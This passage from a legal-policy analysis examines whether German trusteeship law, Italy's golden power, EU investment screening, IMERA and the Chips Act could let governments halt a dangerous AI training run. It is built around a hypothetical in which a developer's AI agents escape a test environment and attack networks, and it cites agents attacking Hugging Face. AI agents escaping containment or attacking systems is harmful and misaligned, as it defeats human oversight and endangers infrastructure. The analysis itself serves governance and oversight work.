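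The ministry decides alone, and its order takes effect when the official gazette publishes it. An order lasts up to six months, and the ministry can renew it while the conditions are met. The trustee can have the same powers over votes, managers and assets as in the Gazprom case. The trustee must try to keep the business going and may not sell the shares. The company pays the costs.

Owners can challenge the order only in the Federal Administrative Court. A lawsuit does not suspend the trusteeship, and even if the judges annul it, they can let the trustee's earlier decisions stand.

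If trusteeship is not enough, the Act lets the state change the company's capital, for instance by issuing new shares that only state-owned bodies may buy. The state came to own Gazprom Germania this way. Since 2023 it can also order the transfer of individual assets. It can expropriate the owners' shares only if a temporary trusteeship cannot secure the supply. It must then pay market value and privatise the company again once supplies are safe, although nobody can sue to force the privatisation.

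### Rosneft Deutschland

In September 2022 the ministry used section 17 against two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. They owned stakes in refineries at Schwedt, Karlsruhe and Vohburg, and accounted for about 13% of Germany's refining capacity, according to Volksstimme's *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*. The Schwedt refinery, built to process Russian crude, supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport. The order, BMWK's *Anordnung gemäß § 17 des Energiesicherungsgesetzes* (2022), took effect on 16 September and ran until 15 March 2023.

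Rosneft complained that the ministry had not heard it before issuing the order and that the order was disproportionate (DW, *German court upholds Russian Rosneft subsidiary takeover*, 2023). The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case on 14 March 2023, the day before the trusteeship's first term ended. The court held that section 17(1) is constitutional (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*, 2023). It assessed the order by the facts and forecasts available when the ministry issued it, according to a letter published by Rosneft Deutschland (2026).

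Both parts of that result would help a government facing an AI emergency. German law lets an authority skip the hearing if delay would be dangerous, and a developer that knew a takeover was coming could send the weights abroad within hours. Officials would also not have to prove later that the feared disaster would have happened. But the case concerned a company whose importance to Berlin's fuel supply was easy to show. Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023) described many questions of constitutional, EU and international law as still open.

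The ministry renewed the order six times, the last time until March 2026, according to *Germany* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Then the legal basis changed. In July 2025 the EU tightened its sanctions on Russian-controlled companies but exempted those under a member state's trusteeship, according to an expert's testimony to a parliamentary committee in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 20. Sitzung* (2025). Germany added a matching section 6a to its foreign trade law in February 2026. Later that month the ministry placed the two companies under trusteeship indefinitely, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management*. The Commission had already cleared the arrangement under its merger rules.

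In late 2026 the regulator still controls the companies, and Rosneft still owns them. The regulator's control was originally limited to six months but has now lasted more than four years. Rosneft has sued over the open-ended order, but the German news report *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026) said in October that the case is on hold. Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament who had failed to get the Schwedt refinery nationalised under the previous government, said in MOZ's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt* that with hindsight the state should have expropriated Rosneft at once.

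### Why the German laws do not fit AI

If country A or country B in the hypothetical case were Germany, its government could not use section 17 to take over the developer or the data centre's operator. The German definition of critical infrastructure that the section uses also covers information technology and telecommunications, as TH Wildau's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* shows, but the section applies only to the energy sector. If the developer's group also ran a large power station, the first condition might be met, but the danger would still have to concern the energy supply.

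Foreign trade law is not a much better basis for a takeover. Section 6a is about carrying out sanctions, as its heading in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (2026) shows. The government could use Section 6 against Gazprom because a foreign buyer was involved. The hypothetical developer has no foreign buyer, though the government might have an argument for using Section 6 if the developer tried to sell its model weights abroad.

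Even if Parliament deleted the words "in the energy sector", section 17 would not solve the problem, because it addresses the danger that a company will stop working. With a runaway model, the danger is that the company will carry on. A trustee who had to keep the business going could protect the services that hospitals buy from a data centre. The trustee might also pause one project to save the rest of the company, but would have a weak legal case for doing so if the training run was the company's main business.

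### What an AI law would need

A law modelled on the Energy Security Act would have to change most of the Act's main terms. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical draft, not an existing proposal.

| | Energy Security Act | Comparable AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Operators of critical energy infrastructure | Developers training models above a set amount of compute, and companies that store the weights for them |
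| Danger | The company fails and energy supplies suffer | The developer cannot or will not keep control of a model, and serious harm threatens |
| Trustee's task | Keep the company operating | Contain the model, and continue only what is safe |
| Powers | Votes, managers, disposal of assets | The same, plus stopping runs, securing weights and reading code and logs |
| Duration | Six months, renewable | A few weeks, renewable on new evidence |

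The danger would be the hardest part of the law to define. Officials can measure how much fuel a refinery delivers, but they have no comparable measure of control over a model. The law could list events that are easier to prove, such as agents breaking out of a test environment, somebody copying the weights without permission, or a developer refusing access to its logs. The hypothetical developer would meet the first condition but would argue that it had fixed the fault, so the law would also have to specify whether a past escape is enough.

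Section 23a of the Energy Security Act is a possible model for access to technical material. It allows the ministry to order a company to hand over documents and to let others use its intellectual property, but only for building gas pipelines. An AI version would have to cover weights, code and passwords, and probably require key employees to help for a short time.

EU law would also affect how a takeover statute is written. A takeover is much harsher than an order to stop, so judges would expect the government to show that a halt had failed or would obviously fail. As with a halt order, a statute on dangerous technologies in general would be less likely to clash with the AI Act than one written only for AI.

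### The trustee's first day

Under such a law, the trustee could take control as soon as the government published its order. The trustee would first instruct the company to end the run, then to keep one copy of the weights offline, block all others, cancel most employees' remote access and preserve the logs. These steps are technically quick if the people with the passwords cooperate.

Trusteeship has an advantage over a police order when the data centre is abroad. Country A's police cannot enter a data centre in country B, but a trustee appointed in A would act for the developer, which is the data centre's customer. The trustee could tell the operator to shut off the rented machines and hand over the backups, probably without help from B's government. That help would become necessary if the operator refused or if somebody had hidden a copy there.

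Dismissing the managers on the first day would often be a mistake, because the trustee would need them to explain what the model had been doing. The trustee could still replace anyone who obstructed the work. Gazprom Germania's administrator worked alongside the existing management for the same reason. Engineers are harder to replace than managers, and a trustee cannot stop them from resigning. Germany found an experienced energy executive in four days, but few people in Europe have run a frontier AI laboratory, and most of those who have work for a competitor.

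Trusteeship also covers only what the company owns. Control of Rosneft Deutschland gave the regulator control of only Rosneft's stakes in the refineries. If a government took over a US laboratory's Dublin subsidiary, it would control a sales office, and the American parent could cut off that office's access to the model within minutes. Trusteeship would be far more useful against a developer with its headquarters and weights in Europe, such as Mistral.

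A government might also decide to keep a powerful model for itself. Gazprom Germania ended up in state ownership, and the Rosneft trusteeship has no end date. An AI law could reduce this risk by requiring an independent body's approval before the trustee resumes training or uses the weights for anything except the investigation.

### Rationing electricity

The older part of the Energy Security Act lets the government restrict who may use electricity, when and for what. It could therefore require data centres to reduce their consumption, or reserve power for hospitals and other priority users. The Bundesnetzagentur, as *load distributor*, would decide how to share out electricity where the supply of more than one region was at stake. A lawsuit would not suspend its orders. The normal maximum fine is only €100,000, but the authorities can also set penalty payments high enough to cancel out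 a company's gain from disobeying.

The government can use these powers only when vital energy supplies are in immediate danger or already disrupted, and the market cannot fix the problem in time or at reasonable cost. Its rules can last up to six months without the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and it must lift them when the danger ends. It may do no more than is strictly necessary to restore the supply.

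In the hypothetical case there is plenty of electricity, so an order under the Act would be unlawful however dangerous the model was. If ministers claimed a shortage as a pretext, the operator could refute them by pointing to the state of the grid. If the escaped agents had attacked power stations, the government could ration electricity, and a training run would be an obvious thing to cut. But if the government only limited the building's total consumption, the operator would choose which machines to turn off and might keep a well-paying AI customer running. The operator could also start its diesel generators. The Act covers oil products as well, but a ban on burning diesel in data centres would need a separate justification and could shut down the hospitals' systems too.

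## Can investment screening restrain an AI company?

No member state has a trusteeship law for AI, but several can already intervene when an AI company is acquired. Under *investment screening*, a government reviews acquisitions on grounds of security or public order and may block them or attach conditions. Italy's version also covers some company decisions that involve no buyer.

### How Italy's golden power works

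Until 2012 the Italian state held special rights in companies it had privatised. The Commission objected that these rights restricted the free movement of capital and freedom of establishment, according to the preamble to the Italian government's *Decreto-legge 15 marzo 2012, n. 21* (2012). That decree-law replaced the special rights with the *golden power*, which lets the government veto or set conditions on transactions and decisions of strategic companies, including companies the state never owned.

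Italy's golden power law first covered defence, energy, transport and communications. In 2019 the government added 5G networks and then the sectors named in the EU's first screening regulation, including data storage, cybersecurity and AI (Andersen, *Golden Power*, 2026). Italian and other EU buyers now have to notify the government of takeovers in some sectors, such as energy, health and finance, but not AI. The law therefore normally applies to the takeover of an AI company only if the buyer is from outside the EU or is an EU company controlled from outside it.

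An AI company with strategic assets can come before the government in four main ways:

- A non-EU buyer takes control of it, or acquires at least 10% of its votes or capital in an investment worth €1 million or more.
- The company transfers its strategic assets, or control over them, to a non-EU party, or moves its seat out of the EU.
- The company changes what it uses those assets for, changes its corporate purpose or dissolves itself. No foreigner needs to be involved.
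- Somebody founds a company with such assets, and a non-EU shareholder holds at least 10%.

The Italian government can exempt deals within a corporate group from screening, but not deals that involve a non-EU party and concern intellectual property in AI. An Italian subsidiary therefore could not transfer a model to its American parent without notifying the government. Weights that a company keeps secret would probably count as intellectual property, because Italian law protects trade secrets as industrial property.

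A company must notify the government of its own decision within ten days and before carrying it out, and the decision has no effect in the meantime. The government then has 45 days to act. It can pause this period once to question the company, which must answer within ten days, and once to question third parties, which have twenty days. If the government does not act in time, the deal can go ahead.

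The government can use a veto only when conditions would not be enough. In exceptional cases it can oppose an acquisition, and the buyer then loses its voting rights and must sell the shares within a year. Decisions that breach a veto or condition are void, and the government can order the parties to reverse them at their own expense. Fines can reach twice the value of the transaction and must be at least 1% of the companies' combined turnover. If a company fails to notify, the government can open proceedings itself.

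Companies submitted 835 transactions in 2024, counting preliminary enquiries, against 83 in 2019, according to Andersen. The government blocked only two.

Under the law, a government can veto a company's own decision only if the decision creates an exceptional situation that existing sector rules do not cover and threatens grave harm to the security of networks and facilities or to the continuity of supplies. A decision involving a model that might break into power grids could meet this test. The company would argue that the AI Act already covers the subject, but that argument is weak while the model is still in training.

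In December 2025 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, also limited what can trigger the golden power. A shareholder had pledged shares as security for a loan but kept the voting rights. The court held that the golden power does not give the government general control over company transactions. The pledge did not trigger it because the pledge had not yet changed who owned or controlled the strategic assets.

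### Pirelli: conditions without a takeover

Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned group, bought into the tyre maker Pirelli in 2015, when Italian law did not treat Pirelli as strategic. Pirelli later developed Cyber Tyre, which collects data through sensors inside the tyre, and the government brought the company under the golden power. In 2023 the main shareholders had to notify the government when they renewed their agreement on how to run Pirelli, and the government imposed conditions to protect the company's independence and technology. Its June decree barred Sinochem from directing Pirelli's management and left the choice of chief executive to Camfin, the main Italian shareholder.

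The dispute resumed in 2026. Sinochem proposed moving Cyber Tyre into a separate company, and Pirelli's board refused in February. Camfin and Sinochem each told the government they would not renew their agreement, due to expire in May. On 9 April the cabinet imposed new conditions on Sinochem's holding companies, continuing those of 2023 and strengthening the Italian shareholder's role, as Andersen recounts.

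Pirelli was not being taken over on either occasion. A government could similarly decide who may appoint the managers of an AI company with a large foreign shareholder, or who may see its research. But neither decree stopped Pirelli from developing Cyber Tyre. The decrees were meant to keep the technology in trusted hands, whereas officials in the hypothetical case fear the technology itself.

### UniCredit: conditions that ended a deal

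In April 2025 Italy's government allowed UniCredit, a large bank, to buy its domestic rival Banco BPM on five conditions. UniCredit had to leave Russia within nine months and could not reduce the number of branches. The other three conditions concerned its lending compared with deposits, its project finance and its holdings of securities. UniCredit said it could not complete the deal in time on these terms.

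The regional administrative court in Rome ruled in July that the government was entitled to intervene on security grounds. It upheld the conditions on Russia and on securities but sent those on lending and project finance back for reconsideration, as Avaz's *Italijanska premijerka odnijela pobjedu na sudu u Rimu* reported. The Commission, which had cleared the merger under its competition rules in June, gave its preliminary view in a letter that all five conditions were incompatible with EU law, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek news site Reporter. It said it knew of no banking deal in the EU that had posed a real and sufficient threat to public security.

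UniCredit withdrew its offer that month. In November 2025 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy, arguing that it had interfered unjustifiably in economic matters, restricted the free movement of capital and intruded on the European Central Bank's powers. Il Post's *La Commissione Europea ha avviato una procedura d'infrazione contro l'Italia* (2025) reported that Italy had two months to change the law and that its economy minister promised to comply. UniCredit appealed to the Council of State. No court seems to have given a final ruling in either dispute.

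Italy's parliament amended the golden power law in January 2026. When a financial deal also needs approval from European authorities, the government must now wait for their decision before using the golden power. But the amendment also added "national economic and financial security" to the permitted grounds for using it, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rule that states may not restrict free movement for economic reasons.

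A condition requiring an AI company to keep its model weights on secure servers would be easier to defend than a rule about bank branches, because it addresses a security risk directly. If ministers used the sale of an AI company to demand jobs or local investment, they would face the same objection. The case also shows that conditions can end a deal long before a court rules on their legality. That would not help officials who want to stop a training run, because a developer whose buyer walks away can continue training.

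### Germany, France and Spain

Germany requires most buyers from outside the EU to notify the economics ministry if they acquire 20% or more of the votes in a company that develops certain kinds of AI. One category is products that improve their own algorithms and could carry out cyberattacks automatically. This category plausibly includes agents like those in the hypothetical case. The ministry can prohibit the purchase or attach conditions, and it can review a purchase of 25% or more in any sector.

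In France, the economy minister must authorise foreign investments in sensitive activities, and research on AI has been on the list of critical technologies since 2019. If an investor proceeds without permission or breaks a condition, and national interests are at risk, the minister can suspend the investor's voting rights, temporarily restrict the disposal of sensitive assets, and appoint a representative in the company who can block its decisions. The representative might be able to block a decision to continue a training run, but only after an investor had broken the screening rules.

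Since March 2020, Spain has required authorisation when a non-EU investor takes control of, or a stake of at least 10% in, a company working on critical technologies, including AI. All three countries' systems apply only when there is an investment and, unlike Italy's, do not generally require a company to report a change in how it uses its own technology.

### What the new EU regulation changes

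Regulation 2026/1386 is the first EU law to require member states to screen foreign investments. The Parliament approved it on 19 May 2026 and the Council adopted it on 8 June, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). It entered into force on 16 July, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), but will apply only from 17 January 2028.

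From then on, every member state must require prior authorisation for foreign investments in a common list of sectors. The list includes companies that research or develop AI systems "meeting specified criteria" (Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*), so it does not cover every AI company. States may screen more widely (Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026)). The rules also cover foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU, the arrangement in the Hungarian quarry case (Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026)).

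States must also be able to call in deals that nobody notified. Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) gives the period for doing this as at least 15 months and up to five years after completion, depending on the country.

The state where the company is located still makes the final decision on a sale. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026) expects substantial differences between national systems to remain. The Commission and other governments can comment on a sale but cannot veto it. They comment through a cooperation procedure, which the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) describes as reserved for high-risk cases. If the Commission thinks a government has blocked a deal unlawfully, it has to bring infringement proceedings to challenge the decision, as it did over UniCredit.

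### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. The companies hope to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval, according to Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?*. Cherney, Dastin and Godoy's *Le ministère américain de la Justice enquête sur le rachat* reports, citing two unnamed sources, that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an essential distribution point for AI, which is a question of competition rather than security.

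No European government seems to have announced an investment review of the purchase. Three French founders created the company, but it moved its seat to the United States in 2017 and is not legally French, as Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* (2026) points out. French screening applies to French companies and to foreign companies' branches in France, so it could cover at most the platform's French operations. The American company would keep the platform's more than three million models whatever the French government decided.

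### The hypothetical case before a sale

Suppose country A is Italy and the hypothetical developer has only European shareholders. The developer is not selling anything, moving its seat or giving anyone else rights over the model. Continuing the training run does not change the model's ownership, control or purpose, so the government has nothing to veto. If officials argued that the agents' escape had changed who controlled the model, the Council of State's ruling on the pledge would help them slightly, because that ruling requires an actual change of control. But the law covers the company's decisions and transactions, and the company did not decide to let the agents out.

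The golden power would be more useful for stopping a developer from evading a halt imposed under some other law. If the developer sold its weights to an American company, the sale would have no legal effect until the government had considered it. The government could fine the developer and order it to undo the transfer, but that would not delete a copy the buyer already had. The law would probably not apply if the developer sent a copy to another EU country and kept control of it.

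Article 1-bis of the Italian law could go further. It requires companies to submit an annual plan before buying equipment or services for 5G networks, and the government can approve, restrict or reject the plan. If a company breaks the conditions, the cabinet can ban it from the activities concerned. The government may extend these rules by decree to other technologies that matter for cybersecurity, expressly including cloud services. If it added computing power for large training runs, developers would need approval before renting it, and the government could stop a run that breached the conditions. That would be a new use of the article, and the free movement rules would limit it because the machines in this case are in another member state.

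### The hypothetical case after a sale

Now suppose an American company agrees to buy 60% of the developer during the run. Country A gains a great deal of bargaining power for 45 days. It could require the developer to keep the weights in the EU, bar the new owner's staff from seeing them, give officials access to the logs and report every serious incident. It could also require the developer to get government consent before moving key research or machines abroad. These conditions would bind the developer after the sale, and breaking them would carry the penalties already described.

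A condition requiring the developer to stop training would be more doubtful. The buyer did not cause the escape, and the danger would be the same without the sale, so a court might find that the condition had little to do with the acquisition. The condition would also lapse if the parties called off the sale. A narrower condition, requiring the developer to suspend a run if agents break out again until independent experts have examined the run, has a better chance. The government could justify this by the risk that a foreign owner would resist an investigation.

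Country B could review the sale only if the developer had a subsidiary or sensitive assets there. If a foreign company bought the data centre's operator, B could require, as a condition of approval, that the operator remain able to disconnect any customer at the government's request.

Timing limits what screening can do. If the American company had bought the developer a year before the agents escaped, and A had let the 45 days pass, the government could not reopen the sale on the ground that the model later proved dangerous. It would have to wait for another notifiable event, as Italy did with Pirelli. A government that wants to use screening against loss of control therefore has to write the power to suspend training into its approval, before anything has gone wrong.

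## Do the EU's crisis regulations allow a halt?

A crisis law depends on an event rather than a sale, so it might apply to a developer that nobody is trying to buy. The EU's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), or IMERA, is such a law and has applied across the whole internal market since 29 May 2026. The EU's older *Chips Act* (2023) contains separate crisis rules for semiconductors. Legislators wrote both in response to the shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic.

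According to IMERA's preamble, in 2020 member states put up barriers against each other's goods and workers, companies could not find out which restrictions applied where, and the Commission lost several weeks because it had no contingency plan and did not know which national authority to contact. The EU adopted the regulation under its powers over the internal market and the free movement of people. The regulation is meant to keep goods, services and people moving between member states in a crisis and to keep essential supplies available.

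### What counts as a crisis

Article 3 of IMERA defines a crisis as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden, natural or man-made event of extraordinary nature and scale", inside or outside the EU. The event must have, or be capable of having, a severe negative effect on the internal market, and must disrupt free movement or supply chains. Recital 7's examples include forest fires, earthquakes and large-scale cyber attacks. A wave of attacks by escaped AI agents could therefore qualify, since the definition does not depend on who or what carried out the attack.

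The hypothetical incident does not qualify, because no deliveries have stopped and no service has failed.

IMERA has a *vigilance mode* for a threat that could grow into an emergency within six months, and an *emergency mode* for a crisis that already has a significant negative effect on the internal market. The crisis must severely disrupt free movement or supply chains. A supply chain disruption counts only if governments have reacted to it in conflicting ways or probably will.

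Suppose an AI incident knocked out cloud services in several countries, and some governments closed data centres while others kept them open. Their conflicting reactions would help meet the test for the emergency mode. But one aim of that mode is to remove obstacles to trade, and the closures would be among them.

In the hypothetical case, officials would have a better argument for the vigilance mode if they could show that the escape might lead to an emergency within six months. But they would gain little from it. National authorities would monitor the supply of goods and services that the Council had listed as critically important, and would ask companies about capacity, stocks and bottlenecks. The companies could decline to answer.

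To activate either mode, the Commission consults a board of national representatives and makes a proposal, which the Council may adopt as an implementing act by its usual qualified majority. The Council can activate the emergency mode without first activating the vigilance mode. For the emergency mode, both institutions need "concrete and reliable evidence". They consider, among other things, how many people depend on the disrupted sector, whether substitutes exist and whether companies have failed to solve the problem themselves. Each activation lasts at most six months, and the Council can extend it by up to six months at a time. The Council does not seem to have activated either mode so far.

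### What the EU can do in an emergency

When the Council activates the emergency mode, it can also adopt a list of "crisis-relevant" goods and services, meaning those that are essential for responding to the crisis and hard to do without. The Commission then has five main tools:

| Tool | When the Commission may use it | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Severe shortage of a listed good or service, or an imminent threat of one | Yes, if it explains why |
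| Priority-rated request | Severe and persistent shortage of a listed good that other measures cannot relieve | Yes, without giving reasons |
| Faster product approval | Shortage of a listed good | Does not arise, because the tool relaxes the rules |
| Buying on behalf of member states | Two or more governments ask for it | Yes, like any seller |
| Recommendations | A government reports a shortage | Does not arise, because they go to governments, which need not follow them |

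All five are meant to get more of something to the people who need it. None lets the Commission or the Council order a company to stop production, close a site or withdraw a service, and IMERA doesn't give national governments that power either.

Officials would not learn much about a dangerous model from these tools. An information request may cover production capacity, stocks, expected output for the next three months and disruptions in supply, but not a developer's logs or the behaviour of its agents. IMERA also sets no fine for a company that fails to answer.

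A company that accepts a *priority-rated request* must fill that order before its other customers' orders. It receives a fair price, and its other customers cannot claim damages for the resulting delays. If it accepts and then deliberately fails to deliver, the Commission can fine it up to €100,000. These requests cover only goods, so if computing power ran short, the Commission could not use them to ask a cloud company to serve hospitals before a training run.

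If the Council had listed computing services, the Commission and the member states could instead jointly lease capacity in a data centre, which would leave fewer machines for AI training. But the operator would have to agree. If it broke its contract with the developer to make room, it would have to pay damages, because the protection from such claims applies only to accepted priority requests.

IMERA comes closest to allowing a halt through *voluntary crisis protocols*. Under Article 10 the Commission can help companies draw up these protocols, which set out what each participant will do once the Council activates the emergency mode. AI developers could use one to commit to suspending training. This would give a concrete result to the meeting with the laboratories that von der Leyen announced in September. However, a company that broke its commitment would face no penalty under IMERA, and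 the protocol would start only after a crisis had disrupted the internal market. Competition rules would also still apply to such an agreement.

Article 12 requires the Commission to run stress tests at least every two years, with scenarios for particular sectors. The Commission could choose loss of control over an AI model as a scenario, and the published results would show which powers were missing.

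### The stronger version of 2022

The Commission originally proposed stronger powers. Under its "Single Market Emergency Instrument" of September 2022, companies would have had to accept priority-rated orders or give serious reasons for refusing. The Commission could have made information requests binding, fined companies that disobeyed, and pressed governments to build up strategic reserves. Many governments and business associations thought this too intrusive.

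The Parliament and the Council kept the two modes but removed most of the compulsion. A company can now turn down a priority request without explanation. They also removed strategic reserves from the text. Governments that would not let the Commission tell a mask factory which customers to serve first would probably hesitate to let it close an AI laboratory. Even the 2022 version would not have allowed a halt. It would have forced companies to supply more, or to supply different customers.

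### When IMERA would forbid a halt

IMERA could also get in the way of a national halt. Article 21 prohibits governments from introducing certain restrictions in response to an emergency while the emergency mode is active. Four of them matter for AI:

- measures with no time limit;
- bans on exporting listed goods or services to other member states;
- restrictions on services between member states that disrupt the supply of listed goods or services, or cause or worsen a shortage of them;
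- discrimination between companies according to where they have their registered office, headquarters or main place of business.

For these restrictions, Article 21 removes the public security defence that governments have under the free movement rules. According to Recital 43, the listed restrictions are "manifestly disproportionate" and should be assessed under the regulation itself, not the treaty. The argument would therefore be about whether the order was one of the listed restrictions.

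Suppose that AI agents in the hypothetical case have now crippled networks in ten countries. The Council has activated the emergency mode and listed cloud computing and AI tools that defend networks. Country B orders the operator to close the whole data centre where the developer is training its model. Article 21 would probably forbid the closure, because security firms in other member states also use the centre and would lose a listed service during the emergency.

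If B ordered the operator to cut off only the developer, the answer would probably be different. The order would not cause a shortage, because an unfinished model has no customers and ending the run would free machines for the operator to rent to somebody else.

Withdrawing a finished model would be harder to defend. If network defenders in other countries relied on the model, a national ban could breach Article 21 even if the model had started the emergency. The Council could avoid this conflict by leaving that type of AI service off the list or amending the list later. A government that expects to need a halt should try to influence the list early, although a qualified majority can outvote it.

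An open-ended halt would be unlawful during an emergency mode even if no AI service were listed. Under Article 20, a government must also lift its measures as soon as they are no longer justified and inform those affected before a measure takes effect. The article sets no minimum notice, so officials who fear that the developer will copy its weights abroad could probably hand over the order moments before it took effect.

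Country B could invoke Article 2(6), under which IMERA applies "without prejudice to" the member states' responsibility for national security and their power to safeguard essential state functions, including law and order. It would argue that stopping an uncontrolled model is a matter of national security. It would also argue that Article 2(6) must have some effect, because Article 21 leaves no other room for justification.

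The developer would cite the Court's rule that invoking national security does not make EU law inapplicable. It could add that governments justified most of their 2020 restrictions by citing public safety, and that Article 21 would mean little if any public safety reason were enough. The developer would probably win if B had closed the whole data centre as a precaution. If B had cut off one developer on specific evidence, a court might well accept the security argument, but it would probably not need to, since that order is unlikely to breach Article 21.

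IMERA also excludes several fields, including medicines, semiconductors, electricity and other energy products, financial services and defence products. The prohibitions in Article 21 still apply to medicines, but not to chips or electricity. Country B could therefore hold up a shipment of chips to another member state during an emergency without breaching Article 21, though it would still have to justify this under the free movement rules. A complete server would probably count as an ordinary product, even though it contains chips. Cutting the data centre's electricity might still fall under Article 21, because customers abroad would lose the same computing services.

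### The Chips Act's crisis stage

IMERA excludes semiconductors because they already have their own crisis rules in the Chips Act. The Act is meant to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers and build up its chip industry, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Chips Act*. If supplies fail, the Council can activate a "crisis stage".

Activation has two conditions. First, serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU, must cause significant shortages. Second, these shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products used by critical sectors, to the point of seriously harming those sectors. *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the terms "serious disruptions", "significant shortages" and "essential products" have no definitions of their own. This leaves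 the Commission considerable latitude, but it needs concrete and reliable evidence before it can propose activation to the Council.

The test concerns how many chips are available, not how they are used. If AI companies bought so many chips that makers of medical equipment could not get any, the conditions might be met. Training a dangerous model while chips were plentiful would not meet them.

Once the crisis stage is active, the Commission can require information from chip companies, buy chips for member states that ask it to, and issue *priority-rated orders*. Companies must accept these orders, unlike requests under IMERA, but only some chip companies can receive them. The Act gives a special status, with faster permits, to certain new kinds of chip plant in the EU and to foundries, which make chips that other companies have designed. In return, these plants must accept priority-rated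 orders. Other chip companies have the same duty if they agreed to it when they received public support. The Commission can also issue an order to a chip company in the EU if a foreign government has already imposed a priority order on it and critical sectors in Europe would suffer as a result.

The Council does not seem to have activated the crisis stage, even when a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities over the chipmaker Nexperia threatened supplies to European carmakers in autumn 2025. The most forceful European step in that dispute came from the Dutch government, which used a 1952 national law to gain a veto over decisions of the Chinese-owned company. Like the two EU regulations, that law is meant to keep goods available, but it let ministers control a company's decisions, which neither regulation does.

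### The proposed Chips Act 2.0

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal published on 3 June, would replace the 2023 Act but keep its definition of a semiconductor crisis almost word for word. As under the current Act, the Council would activate the crisis stage by qualified majority for up to 12 months, twice as long as under IMERA, and could prolong it.

The proposal would mainly change who could receive a priority-rated order. Companies along the whole supply chain could obtain the special status, including makers of materials and equipment, packaging firms (which assemble finished chips) and some designers. The Commission could also send orders to "strategic projects", large ventures that involve more than one member state and reduce the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers.

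The orders would remain a last resort. The Commission would have to hear the company first and consider the cost of changing its production. It could not issue an order that the company was technically unable to carry out or that would threaten the company's survival. A company that refused an order without such a reason would face a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion a year, the maximum would be about €41,000 a day.

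The Commission could also require information before a crisis began. If it learned of a risk of serious disruption, it could, after consulting the member states, question any company in the supply chain that sells in the EU, including foreign chip companies such as Nvidia. Companies could be fined up to €300,000 for false, incomplete or late answers. If AI developers' demand seemed to be causing a shortage, the Commission might ask who was buying the chips, which would help officials learn where large training runs were possible. But it could ask only for what it needed to assess the supply risk, and the proposal restricts the use of the answers to the purposes of the Act.

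On 27 August 2026 Freshfields said the text was still a Commission proposal and might change before adoption. It expected the wider circle of recipients to be among the most disputed points. The current Act took about 19 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, its successor would become law around the start of 2028.

### Could priority orders take chips from AI companies?

A priority-rated order moves one customer ahead of another, so in principle it could leave an AI company waiting for its chips. The main obstacle is that the Commission cannot send such an order to a factory in Taiwan. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced types, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum. Freshfields quotes an estimate that one manufacturer makes about 90%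 of all leading-edge chips. That manufacturer is TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips and has most of its plants in Taiwan.

Freshfields' example of an event that could meet the crisis test is a breakdown at such a manufacturer caused by war, blockade or natural disaster. European AI companies would then stop receiving new chips even if the Commission ordered nothing, and no European plant could make substitutes.

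Priority-rated orders could even help AI companies. Only users in critical sectors and their suppliers can benefit from them, but the proposal's list of 13 sectors includes digital infrastructure, and the directive it follows counts cloud and data centre providers under that heading. If AI chips ran short, a data centre operator might ask the Commission to give its order priority. The Commission would have to be satisfied that the shortage threatened the operator's essential services, and renting machines for a training run would hardly count as an essential service. But those machines might be difficult to separate from the ones that serve hospitals or banks.

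AI companies also need parts that Europe does produce. The Commission counts power electronics and photonics (chips that use light to carry data) among the EU's strengths, and large data centres use both. During a severe shortage, an order that sent power chips to makers of hospital equipment or railway signals could delay the opening of a new data centre, but it would not affect machines already running.

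This could change if the EU succeeds in making advanced chips itself. The proposal gives the highest priority to a European foundry for AI chips and other advanced semiconductors, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. The foundry would be a strategic project, so in a crisis the Commission could make it serve critical sectors before AI developers. But it would probably make only a small share of the world's AI chips for years, and developers could still buy elsewhere.

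Even then, the Commission could not use a shortage as a pretext to stop a dangerous project. Crisis-stage measures must be proportionate and limited to what is needed to deal with the disruption, so the Court of Justice could annul an order meant to deny the project chips. In the hypothetical case, there is no shortage, and the developer's chips are already installed in country B. Neither the current Act nor the proposal lets the Commission take back chips a customer has already received.

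## Could the EU withhold its public supercomputers?

If a developer was using computers that the EU had helped to pay for, the EU could withdraw computing time without a crisis law, because it would be acting as an owner rather than a regulator. It would not have to prove that it has the competence to halt AI work, and there would not need to be a shortage, as there must be for chip orders and electricity rationing.

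### Who runs the machines

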